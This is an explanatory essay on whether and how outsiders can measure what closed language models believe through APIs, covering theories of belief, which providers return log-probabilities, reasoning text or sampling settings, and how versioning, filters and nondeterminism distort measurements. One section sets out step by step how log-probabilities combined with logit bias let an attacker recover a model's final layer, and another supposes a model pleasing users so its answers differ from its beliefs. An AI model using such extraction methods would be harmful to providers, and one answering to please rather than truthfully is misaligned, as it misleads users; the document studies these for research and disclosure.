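# Measuring what closed language models believe through an API, and what black-box access leaves out

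## What counts as a belief, and what access means

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies use these models to build products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of the most capable models are closed-weight, meaning the provider keeps the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) on its own servers and outsiders can use the model only through a service. Programmers usually reach that service through an API, an interface that receives text and returns text.

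Knowing what a closed model believes, and how strongly, matters in practice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would need to know how confident the model is in its top suggestion. Anyone who accuses a model of deception also has to show that it believed something other than what it wrote, because to deceive is to mislead knowingly, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) note in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

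Suppose a user wants to know how strongly a closed model believes that the Amazon is longer than the Nile, which a well-read person could be unsure about. Whether she can find out depends on what the service returns and on what a belief is, which philosophers dispute.

### From a prompt to a word

Suppose a user types "Is the Amazon longer than the Nile? Answer Yes or No." Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The embeddings then pass through many layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "longer" can reflect that "Amazon" came before it. A small neural network then transforms each token's numbers separately.

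A model's activations, or hidden states, are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next once training ends.

All the information the model uses to predict the next token must be in the last layer's numbers for the last token. The model uses these numbers to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If "Yes" scores 2.0, "No" scores 1.5, and every other token scores low enough to ignore, the probability of "Yes" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48), or 0.62. The natural logarithm of this probability, about −0.47, is the log-probability, or "logprob" in API documentation.

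A separate step, called decoding, picks a token from these probabilities. The simplest rule is to pick the most likely token every time, but most systems draw at random, often after dividing all the logits by a setting called the temperature. At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and "Yes" comes up 62% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the two logits become 4.0 and 3.0, and "Yes" comes up 73% of the time, although nothing inside the model has changed. The system then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

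The weights, the activations and the full list of logits stay on the provider's server. The user receives the sampled text and, from some services, log-probabilities for a few tokens. Even the text may differ from what the model would write on its own, because the provider may put its own instructions before the user's question, let the model write reasoning that the user never sees, or filter the answer. Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a whole system with a hidden procedure inside it. Strictly speaking, the user is measuring that whole system rather than the language model alone.

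### Black, grey and white boxes

Black-box access lets the user only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, in practice mostly log-probabilities. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the gradients (how much the output changes when a value inside the model changes slightly), and usually the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe a particular person's access to a model. An engineer at the provider may have white-box access to the same model that a chat user can access only as a black box. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, anyone with enough hardware has white-box access. Much of the philosophical literature assumes white-box access.

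### Belief as an internal state

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's schema, a subject holds an attitude toward a proposition, so one person may doubt the same proposition that another hopes or believes. Belief also comes in degrees. Decision theorists call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a subject to have a given belief.

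Representationalists hold that a belief is a state inside the subject that represents the world as being a certain way and plays a certain role in producing behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, calls this probably the dominant view in recent academic philosophy, though he favours a rival. Dennett, in *True Believers*, compares this kind of realism to the way we think about infection. Whether someone carries a virus is an objective fact about what is inside her body. Her symptoms are only evidence of the virus, though a doctor can often use them to guess very reliably whether she has it.

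Herrmann and Levinstein apply the representational picture to language models, partly because they rule out alternatives. One way to measure a person's credence from the outside is to have her announce a probability x, then pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is p, her expected payment is p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²). The derivative with respect to x is 2(p − x), so her expected payment is highest when she announces her real credence, x = p. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7 and 70 cents if she announces 1.

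A model can't receive money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Some researchers add that its behaviour is more limited than a person's. But researchers can read and edit every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human subject. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a mark of truth, falsity or confidence that it attaches to a sentence and then uses to work out what to write.

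Such a state counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions. The first is accuracy, meaning that the state should mostly match the truth on questions whose answers we know and expect the model to know. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because many other properties line up with truth on any list of settled facts, such as being accepted by the scientific community. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes (small classifiers trained on activations) that Azaria and Mitchell had built on accuracy alone. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% once the pair added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

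Coherence requires the degrees of belief to roughly obey the laws of probability and to stay about the same when a sentence is reworded. If the state gives 0.6 to "the Amazon is longer than the Nile", it should give about 0.4 to the negation and 0.6 to "the Nile is shorter than the Amazon". One can check this without knowing which river is longer, which is useful for disputed questions. But a state that tracks whether most Westerners believe a sentence would also pass, so coherence alone can't identify belief either.

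Uniformity means that one method of reading the state works across subjects. If it holds, a researcher could test her method on capital cities and then trust it on rivers. The evidence here is slightly against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark, whom Herrmann and Levinstein cite, found that the direction representing truth in the activations seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

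Finally, the model has to use the state when it produces text. To test this, the researcher alters the activations so that the supposed marker of truth becomes a marker of falsity, then checks whether the model's judgements get correspondingly worse.

Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any existing model has a state that meets all four criteria. They think that if none does, it would probably not be very useful to speak of beliefs.

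An outside user can check whether the answers about rivers are accurate and coherent, but no number of API calls will let her check uniformity or use, because these concern an internal state and the effects of editing it. Two systems could return the same text to every prompt even if only one of them used an internal marker of truth to produce it. On the representational account, the lack of access to activations is therefore a limit in principle. Her estimate of what the model believes may still be excellent, but she has to infer it from the model's outputs.

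### Belief as the best prediction of behaviour

Dennett himself sympathized with interpretationism, which he said makes asking whether someone has a belief more like asking whether she has style or talent. We answer such questions by making sense of what a person does, and there is no organ we could examine to find the answer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his test, on which a system counts as a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has desires and beliefs and acts sensibly on them.

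In Goldstein and Lederman's version of the view, which is meant for chatbots, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder start from this version. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that it sets a low bar, since it requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

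Measuring a model's beliefs from its behaviour requires an assumption about what the model wants, and the results are only as reliable as that assumption. If the model accepts a bet that the Amazon is longer, for example, we learn something about its view of rivers only if we assume it is trying to win.

On this account, a model's answers to prompts settle what it believes, and its activations are not part of the definition. Lack of access to activations is therefore a practical limit. Activations might make prediction easier, or help with situations that a user can't stage through an API, but a user with enough queries to a stable system could determine what the model believes without them.

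The first of two objections to this definition concerns the word "rational". Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a next-word predictor's probabilistic predictions are bound to be incoherent, and that a bookmaker could exploit them. Suppose the model gives 70% to the Amazon being longer and 40% to its not being longer. It should then be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the Amazon is longer, and 40 cents for one that pays a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the model loses 10 cents either way. This would rule out beliefs if belief required perfect rationality, but the definition only requires good enough prediction. As Smolin and Wilder point out, people violate the probability axioms too.

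Instability is the harder problem. A model's answer may change when a question is worded slightly differently, which makes it difficult to credit the model with any settled view. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), think this is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that these models have beliefs, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case the user has to decide whether she is asking about this conversation or about the model in general. The second is that one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varying answers, so that what the model says differs from what it believes. The second reply preserves the idea that the model has beliefs but makes its text a less reliable guide to them, which is a problem for anyone measuring from outside.

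Goldstein and Levinstein also judge that the question will be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, because behavioural evidence about models is limited while "we have perfect internal access". For a closed model, only the provider's staff have that access, so outsiders can't act on the argument for looking inside, even if it is sound for open models. Behavioural evidence has meanwhile grown richer. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves describe coding agents that break a goal into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. The provider's staff may need behavioural evidence too, since *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that internals alone don't identify a model's beliefs and that behavioural study should come first.

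### The view that there is nothing to measure

Some critics think neither account applies to language models. Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, holds that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". If he is right, a number given for the model's belief about the Amazon doesn't measure a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that he has confused what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth in some domains because it helps them do that. Likewise, keeping track of which sentences are true could be a good way to predict text. This reply defeats the argument from sequence prediction, but it only shows that models *could* have beliefs. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) also criticise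 attempts to debunk the idea that models have mental lives.

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every successful prediction they make from a model's inferred degree of belief and still deny that it is a belief. This disagreement hardly matters for forecasting what the model will do next, but it matters much more if someone wants to call an answer a lie.

### Four numbers that look like the belief

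In the rivers example, the user could get four different numbers, each of which someone might report as "the model's confidence that the Amazon is longer".

| Quantity | How the user gets it | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "Yes" | Reads it from the log-probabilities | 0.62 |
| Frequency of "Yes" | Asks 100 times at temperature 0.5 and counts | 73 in 100 |
| Stated probability | Asks for a percentage and reads the reply | 40% |
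| Latent belief | Infers it from many different answers | 0.45 |

The token probability is the probability of the next word after this particular prompt, and some of it may have nothing to do with rivers. If the model also gives "Yes" a probability of 0.58 when the user asks whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon, the two probabilities add up to 1.20, and part of what she has measured is the model's tendency to say yes.

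The frequency would settle near the token probability if the service sampled the answer directly at temperature 1. Here the lower temperature raises the frequency. Hidden reasoning could raise or lower it, since the model would then answer after different text each time. Sampling noise also affects it, so another 100 runs might give 69 or 78.

The model produces the stated "40%" token by token, as it produces all its text, and has no direct access to its own output probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues therefore see no guaranteed relationship between a probability that a model writes down and the one it assigns to an answer. The written number may still predict the model's choices better than the 0.62 does, but that has to be tested.

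The latent belief can only be inferred from several replies together. Suppose the model accepts a bet that wins two points if the Amazon is longer and loses one if it isn't, but refuses a bet that wins one point or loses one. A player who maximises expected points takes the first bet only if her credence is above one third, and the second only if it is above one half. So the model acts as if its credence is between one third and one half. Smolin and Wilder combine the answers to sixteen differently worded requests into one such estimate, treating each answer as a noisy sign of the same underlying number.

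A representationalist would treat all four as outputs and the belief as whatever internal state produces them, if there is one. An interpretationist would take the latent belief as the best estimate of what the model believes and the other three as evidence for it. The token probability requires grey-box access, while the other three need only text, though the frequency and the latent belief take many more queries.

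## What current APIs return and withhold

The user who wants the probability of "Yes" in the rivers example can't get it from GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's flagship models. She can probably get it from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, if she turns its reasoning off. The rules differ by provider and model, and they change often enough that any list of them needs a date.

Most of the rules concern a few settings. Reasoning effort controls how much hidden reasoning a model generates before it answers, and on OpenAI's recent models it runs from "none" to "max". The sampling parameters, which include temperature, control how the system draws tokens. Top_p limits the draw to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to a chosen value, while top_k keeps a fixed number of them. Some APIs also let the user prefill a reply by writing its first words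 for the model to continue. After the prefill "Of Yes and No, I choose", the next token will very likely be the answer.

The table gives the rules as they stood on the dates shown. The OpenAI rows come from *Using GPT-6* and, for reasoning text, *Using GPT-5.6*, whose features carry over to GPT-6. Anthropic's rules come from its guide for developers moving to Claude Opus 5. The evidence on Google is thinner, consisting of a blog announcement by Dong (2025), *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, and a forum reply to a question from J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. DeepSeek's guide to R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, is older but is included for contrast. A dash means the source contains no rule.

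| Models | Date | Log-probabilities | Sampling parameters | Prefilling | Reasoning text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 Nov 2026 | No | No | – | Encrypted | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 25 Nov 2026 | Only at effort "none" | Only at effort "none" | – | Encrypted | No |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | 31 Aug 2026 | – | Default values only | Error | Omitted; summary on request | No |
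| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash (Dong) | July 2025 | Yes, on Vertex AI | – | – | – | No |
| Google: Gemini 3 models (reply to J_Kvt) | Aug 2026 | No | – | – | – | No |
| DeepSeek: R1 | 2025 | Error | Accepted, no effect | Yes, in beta | Full text | From the public weights |

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and every log-probability setting from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept "none", so no permitted request to them returns a log-probability. The other three models do accept it, so a user can move between black-box and grey-box access by changing one setting. But the log-probabilities returned with reasoning off describe the model's prediction when it answers straight away, whereas GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at "medium" effort by default.

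The rule is older than GPT-6. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 return an error if a request includes these settings at any effort level other than "none", and the original gpt-5, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano return one at every effort level. GPT-5.6 also accepts "none", but OpenAI's guide to it doesn't mention log-probabilities. The same rule probably applies, since it applies to models released before and after GPT-5.6, but it is worth checking.

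Defaults can also cause errors. Reasoning effort defaults to "none" on GPT-5.4 but, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, to "medium" on GPT-5.5. A program that doesn't set reasoning effort can therefore work on one model and fail on its successor. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature setting and GPT-5.5 did not.

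OpenAI has since released newer models, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. TrustList, a software directory, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra* that the model also rejects effort "none". If that is right and OpenAI still offers log-probabilities only at that setting, this model doesn't offer them either.

Anthropic is stricter about sampling. Since Claude Opus 4.7, the API has returned an error for any temperature, top_p or top_k other than the default. Anthropic's guide lists no setting for log-probabilities, and the company didn't offer them on earlier Claude models.

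Prefilling also returns an error on these models. Anthropic suggests structured outputs instead, which force a reply into a fixed format. A format could limit the reply to "Yes" or "No", but it wouldn't let the user write the words that come before the answer.

Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, but the "thinking" block in its response has an empty text field. Users still pay for the reasoning tokens. They can request a summary, which Opus 4.6 returned automatically. Anthropic warns developers that the change to an empty field produces no error. Users can also turn thinking off, except at the two highest effort levels. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons and lacks this option, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

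OpenAI's API returns reasoning in encrypted form. Users can't read it, but they can send it back with their next request so that the model can use its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek's API for R1 returned the whole reasoning text in a separate field but rejected requests for log-probabilities. R1 is open-weight, though, so users who run it themselves can read both the log-probabilities and the activations.

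### Log-probabilities since GPT-3

OpenAI's first API, which opened in 2020 for GPT-3, returned log-probabilities for several of the most likely tokens at each position. It could also score text that the user had written. For example, a user could submit "The Amazon is longer than the Nile" and read the probability of every word after the first. OpenAI left out log-probabilities when it launched an API for its chat models in March 2023. It added them that December, but only for tokens that the model generated.

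Log-probabilities became unavailable again with reasoning models. A developer in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says they have been missing since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The developer who started the thread had used them to judge how far to trust a system's answers, and had to stop when moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini.

Setting reasoning effort to "none" restored them for a few models. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user tabulates the reasoning settings of 22 OpenAI models up to GPT-5.2, of which only gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.2 accept "none".

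Even where OpenAI permits log-probabilities, the API may not return them properly. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer tried several combinations of settings while some users were getting errors. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned twenty, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These are users' tests and not OpenAI's policy, but they show why the documentation alone isn't enough for planning a study.

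If the model answers "Yes" and the API returns only that token's probability, 0.62, the user doesn't know how much of the remaining 0.38 belongs to "No". Some of it may belong to other openings, such as "It" in "It depends on how you measure".

Google's record is less settled. In July 2025, Dong, who worked in developer relations at the company, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. He presented the feature as the end of the black box. Users could request 1 to 20 alternatives per token. In his example, Gemini classifies a lukewarm comment about a restaurant. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214 (a probability of about 97.9%), "Positive" −4.8219 (0.8%) and "Negative" −5.6293 (0.4%).

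That October, developers using the Gemini API, a separate service for the same models, began getting errors. In the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, several report that their code for Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped working overnight, and nobody could find an announcement. One had relied on logprobs for almost a year and said that access kept coming and going. Another found that logprobs still worked through Vertex AI.

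Vertex AI then stopped returning log-probabilities for some Gemini models as well. The first post in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that requests for them began producing an error on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had returned them until that day. A second user wrote that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. But J_Kvt found log-probabilities working on Gemini 2.5 Flash in August 2026, so the Gemini 2.5 failure may have been temporary or limited to some accounts.

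J_Kvt asked Google whether their absence from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash was a bug or a decision. The reply was that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that the 3.X models no longer return them. It reads like an answer from Google's staff and fits the error messages, so Google seems to have removed the feature on purpose. The reply gives no reason and doesn't cover the later Gemini 4 models.

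### How log-probabilities gave away part of a model

Providers have a security reason to be careful with log-probabilities. In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an ordinary API user could recover a closed model's final layer.

A model produces its logits by multiplying its final activations, a list of *d* numbers, by a fixed matrix. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens when *d* is only a few thousand, so the logits can't all vary independently. For example, a tiny model might have two final activations, *a* and *b*, and three tokens whose logits are *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so an outsider can discover this pattern from enough sets of logits and conclude that *d* is 2.

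The real attack does the same with larger matrices. The attacker collects the logits for *n* prompts and makes each set a column of a matrix *Q*. Then *Q* = *WH*, where *W* is the model's final matrix and *H* holds the final activations for each prompt. *Q* never has more than *d* independent columns, however many prompts the attacker adds. She can count them with singular value decomposition, which reveals *d*. The decomposition also recovers *W* up to an unknown invertible matrix *G*. The logits can't determine *G* because *WH* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*H*).

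APIs don't return all the logits, so the attackers made use of a second setting. Logit bias adds a chosen amount to the logits of chosen tokens, and developers use it to ban words or encourage them. Suppose the API returns log-probabilities for the top five tokens. The attacker adds the same large bias *B* to four obscure tokens and one reference token, which pushes all five to the top. Subtracting the reference token's log-probability from that of another token *i* gives

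log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ᵣ = (*z*ᵢ + *B*) − (*z*ᵣ + *B*) = *z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ,

where *z* is the original logit. The bias cancels, and so does the softmax denominator. She then moves on to four more tokens. In this simple form, a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 requests per prompt.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found that *d* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also worked out *d* for gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000.

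Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published a closely related method the same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated *d* for gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000. They were more positive about the leak because the method can also help outsiders identify a model and detect some kinds of update, which makes it easier to hold providers to account.

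The final matrix is only a small part of the model and isn't enough to run gpt-3.5-turbo. But someone who has *WG* and a full set of logits can solve for the final activations, up to the same unknown matrix. Log-probabilities combined with logit bias therefore gave limited access to activations, though only those of the last layer.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing, and report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI's change broke the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities that the cheap attack relied on. OpenAI seems to have kept the two apart on at least one later model. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but rejected requests for log-probabilities.

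### Why providers withhold these outputs

Of the outputs they withhold, providers have said the most about reasoning text. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, OpenAI said its considerations for hiding the raw reasoning included user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring it. Anthropic said in its 2025 documentation for Claude 4 that returning summaries of the reasoning helps prevent misuse.

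They have said much less about the other outputs. OpenAI's guides list the settings developers should remove without explaining why, and a GPT-5 error message quoted on its forum gives no reason beyond the fact that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Anthropic recommends using prompts to guide Claude's behaviour without sampling parameters, but this doesn't explain why it removed them.

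The companies made the 2024 changes in response to the model-stealing attack. I find model stealing a poor explanation for what came later.

 

OpenAI kept returning log-probabilities from GPT-4o after blocking the cheap attack, and Google announced them on Vertex AI sixteen months after Carlini and colleagues published their paper. Both companies evidently thought they could offer log-probabilities safely once the attack was blocked.

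Preventing distillation is a more likely motive. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without paying to develop them. The student model learns more from each query when it trains on the teacher's log-probabilities, which might show 62% for "Yes" and 38% for "No", than when it trains on a sampled "Yes", which shows only that "Yes" was a possible answer. Reasoning text is valuable too, because the student can imitate the steps as well as the answer.

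Providers worry about distillation. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic announced its strongest protections yet against distillation attacks in November 2026. OpenAI's mention of competitive advantage suggests a similar concern. But neither statement gives this as a reason for removing log-probabilities, so that motive remains an inference.

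OpenAI's rule suggests that the company has motives besides preventing distillation. If it wanted only to stop copying, it would have little reason to forbid temperature settings, or to allow log-probabilities again at effort "none". The rule makes more sense if reasoning itself causes a problem. After hidden reasoning, the probability of "Yes" depends on text the user can't see, and the model may have settled on its answer before the visible reply begins. OpenAI may consider that probability misleading, or may not want users to change sampling settings it has tuned for reasoning. This explanation is also an inference.

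A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* theorizes, without giving evidence, that OpenAI had been running a separate calculation to keep information about special tokens out of the log-probabilities and then gave up on it.

### Test calls before a study

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models. A researcher can send a few dozen short requests to find out what her model supports. She should send them through the same service, account and model name that she will use in the study, and save each full response with its date.

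1. **Send the question with no optional settings.** Record the model name, the settings that the response reports and the number of reasoning tokens. In a sample GPT-5.6 Sol response published by Cloudflare, 32 of the 182 output tokens are reasoning tokens, so the count can reveal hidden reasoning even when the text is missing.

2. **Ask for log-probabilities with one, two, five and twenty alternatives.** Do this at the lowest effort the model accepts and again at its default. Record the error code and message if the request fails. Check the contents even if it succeeds, because in the tests reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* some requests came back as successful with no log-probabilities in them. Convert any that do arrive into probabilities and make sure that those for a single position add up to no more than 1.

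3. **Check whether temperature has any effect.** Ask a question with many reasonable answers, such as one developer's request for the opposite of "banana", twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times at 1. If the answers vary just as much at 0, the API is probably ignoring the setting.

4. **Prefill the start of a reply.** Record whether the API returns an error, continues the sentence or starts a new one.

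5. **Ask for the reasoning.** Record whether the response contains full text, a summary, an encrypted block or an empty field, and whether the API lets her turn reasoning off.

The reported value of top_p is 0.98 in Cloudflare's sample, and a developer on OpenAI's forum says that earlier GPT-5 models had the same value fixed. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 98.5% and "No" 1.5%, "Yes" alone reaches the 0.98 threshold, so the system discards "No" before it draws, and a researcher would never see it no matter how many times they asked.

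A researcher should repeat the API calls on the last day of the study, because an API can stop returning some data even when the user's code stays the same. Developers using Gemini 2.5 Flash lost log-probabilities this way.

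## Whether the same system answers each time

Suppose a closed model answers "Yes" to the rivers question 62 times out of 100 in September and 80 times in November. The model may have become more confident that the Amazon is longer, or the provider may have replaced it, put new instructions before the question, or sent some of the requests to a different model. The user can credit a model with a belief only if the answers came from that model, so she first has to consider whether the provider made any of these changes.

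### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues, writing in March 2026, list versioning as one of three problems for research on closed models, because two runs under one model name may not have used the same system. They cite a test that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that the original test contained only primes, so a model that switched from usually saying yes to usually saying no would seem to have lost an ability. In a study of a model's answers about rivers, the same switch would look like a change of belief. Nobody can rerun the test on those versions of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has withdrawn them.

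The credit assignment problem is that an outsider can't tell which part of the system produced an answer. For example, if the system searches the web for river lengths without showing that it did, the answer may reflect the search results more than what the model learned.

The information restriction problem is that providers withhold outputs that researchers need, such as log-probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is an unlikely word but makes physical sense, while "water" does not. A researcher would want to know which word the model gives a higher probability, but the model may never produce either. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both long retired, that returns the probability of a word the user chooses.

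They then set out which research goals each kind of model can serve:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a thing | Yes | Yes |
| Generating solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
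| Explaining a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its internals | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

Measuring how strongly a system believes something is a kind of evaluation, but attributing the belief to the language model inside the system is closer to explaining the system's behaviour, which requires more than evaluation does.

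The table may be too strict about closed models. Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let users pick an exact version, keep it available and give trustworthy assurances about both, and they know of no provider that does all this. But a two-week study doesn't need years of access, and a researcher can test for changes herself. Credit assignment also matters less if she is studying the whole product. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool cares about the output it will get, including the effects of any filters. An interpretationist could also treat the whole system as the believer.

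The table overrates open-weight models that someone else runs. Open weights guarantee a fixed version only to people who run the model themselves or can check the host. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider, and found that 11 gave different outputs from the weights Meta had published. This is evidence against the claim by Michaelov and colleagues that companies hosting these models solve the versioning problem.

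### What can stand between the prompt and the weights

Most chat products put a hidden system prompt (the provider's own instructions) before the user's question. This prompt can change while the model stays the same. That happened three times in 2025 to the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. If a new system prompt told a model to stay neutral on disputed questions, its stated probability for the Amazon might drop from 80% to 50% overnight. Some chat products also draw on a user's past conversations, so earlier questions could affect later answers.

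Filters can distort a measurement by removing answers. Suppose 60 of 100 replies are "Yes" and a filter blocks 20 of those. The user sees 40 "Yes" replies out of 80, and the estimate falls from 60% to 50%. Such blocking is unlikely for claims about rivers but quite possible for claims about weapons or hacking.

With some models, a refused request can also be answered by a second model. Anthropic lets developers have Claude Opus 4.8 answer when Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity filter blocks a request. In a study of what Opus 5 believes about computer security, this feature would mix in Opus 4.8's answers on the most sensitive questions.

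Routing, which decides which server or model handles a request, can go wrong by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, even though they degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Suppose 80% of requests reach a model that outputs "Yes" 62% of the time, and the rest reach one that outputs it 20% of the time. The user will measure a rate of 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 54%, which is neither model's rate.

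Providers can also save money through quantisation, which rounds the weights so that they can be stored in fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that an 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.84% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 78.17% for the original. That difference hardly matters to most users, but rounding can reverse the order of the logits for "Yes" and "No" when they are almost equal, so quantisation is most likely to flip the answers a model is least certain about.

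Finally, the provider can replace the model behind a name. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company noted this in its changelog, but a researcher who didn't read it might have thought that the same model was now giving different answers. Switching models deliberately can also mislead. A request that leaves out the thinking setting runs without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 and with reasoning on Claude Opus 5, so a researcher who changes only the model name also turns on reasoning.

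### Why identical requests can give different answers

Even if none of this happens, the same request can produce different text. At ordinary temperatures, most of the variation comes from random sampling. At temperature 0, the system should always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding), but the answers still vary.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues explained why the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

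He and colleagues show that the order of the additions varies mainly because servers process many users' requests together in batches of varying size. The software that multiplies matrices may split up its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see or control. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the processor's cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will normally compute exactly the same results.

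The resulting differences in the logits are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied, because the system may then output "Yes" on one call and "No" on another. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and a long chain of hidden reasoning contains many points where this can happen.

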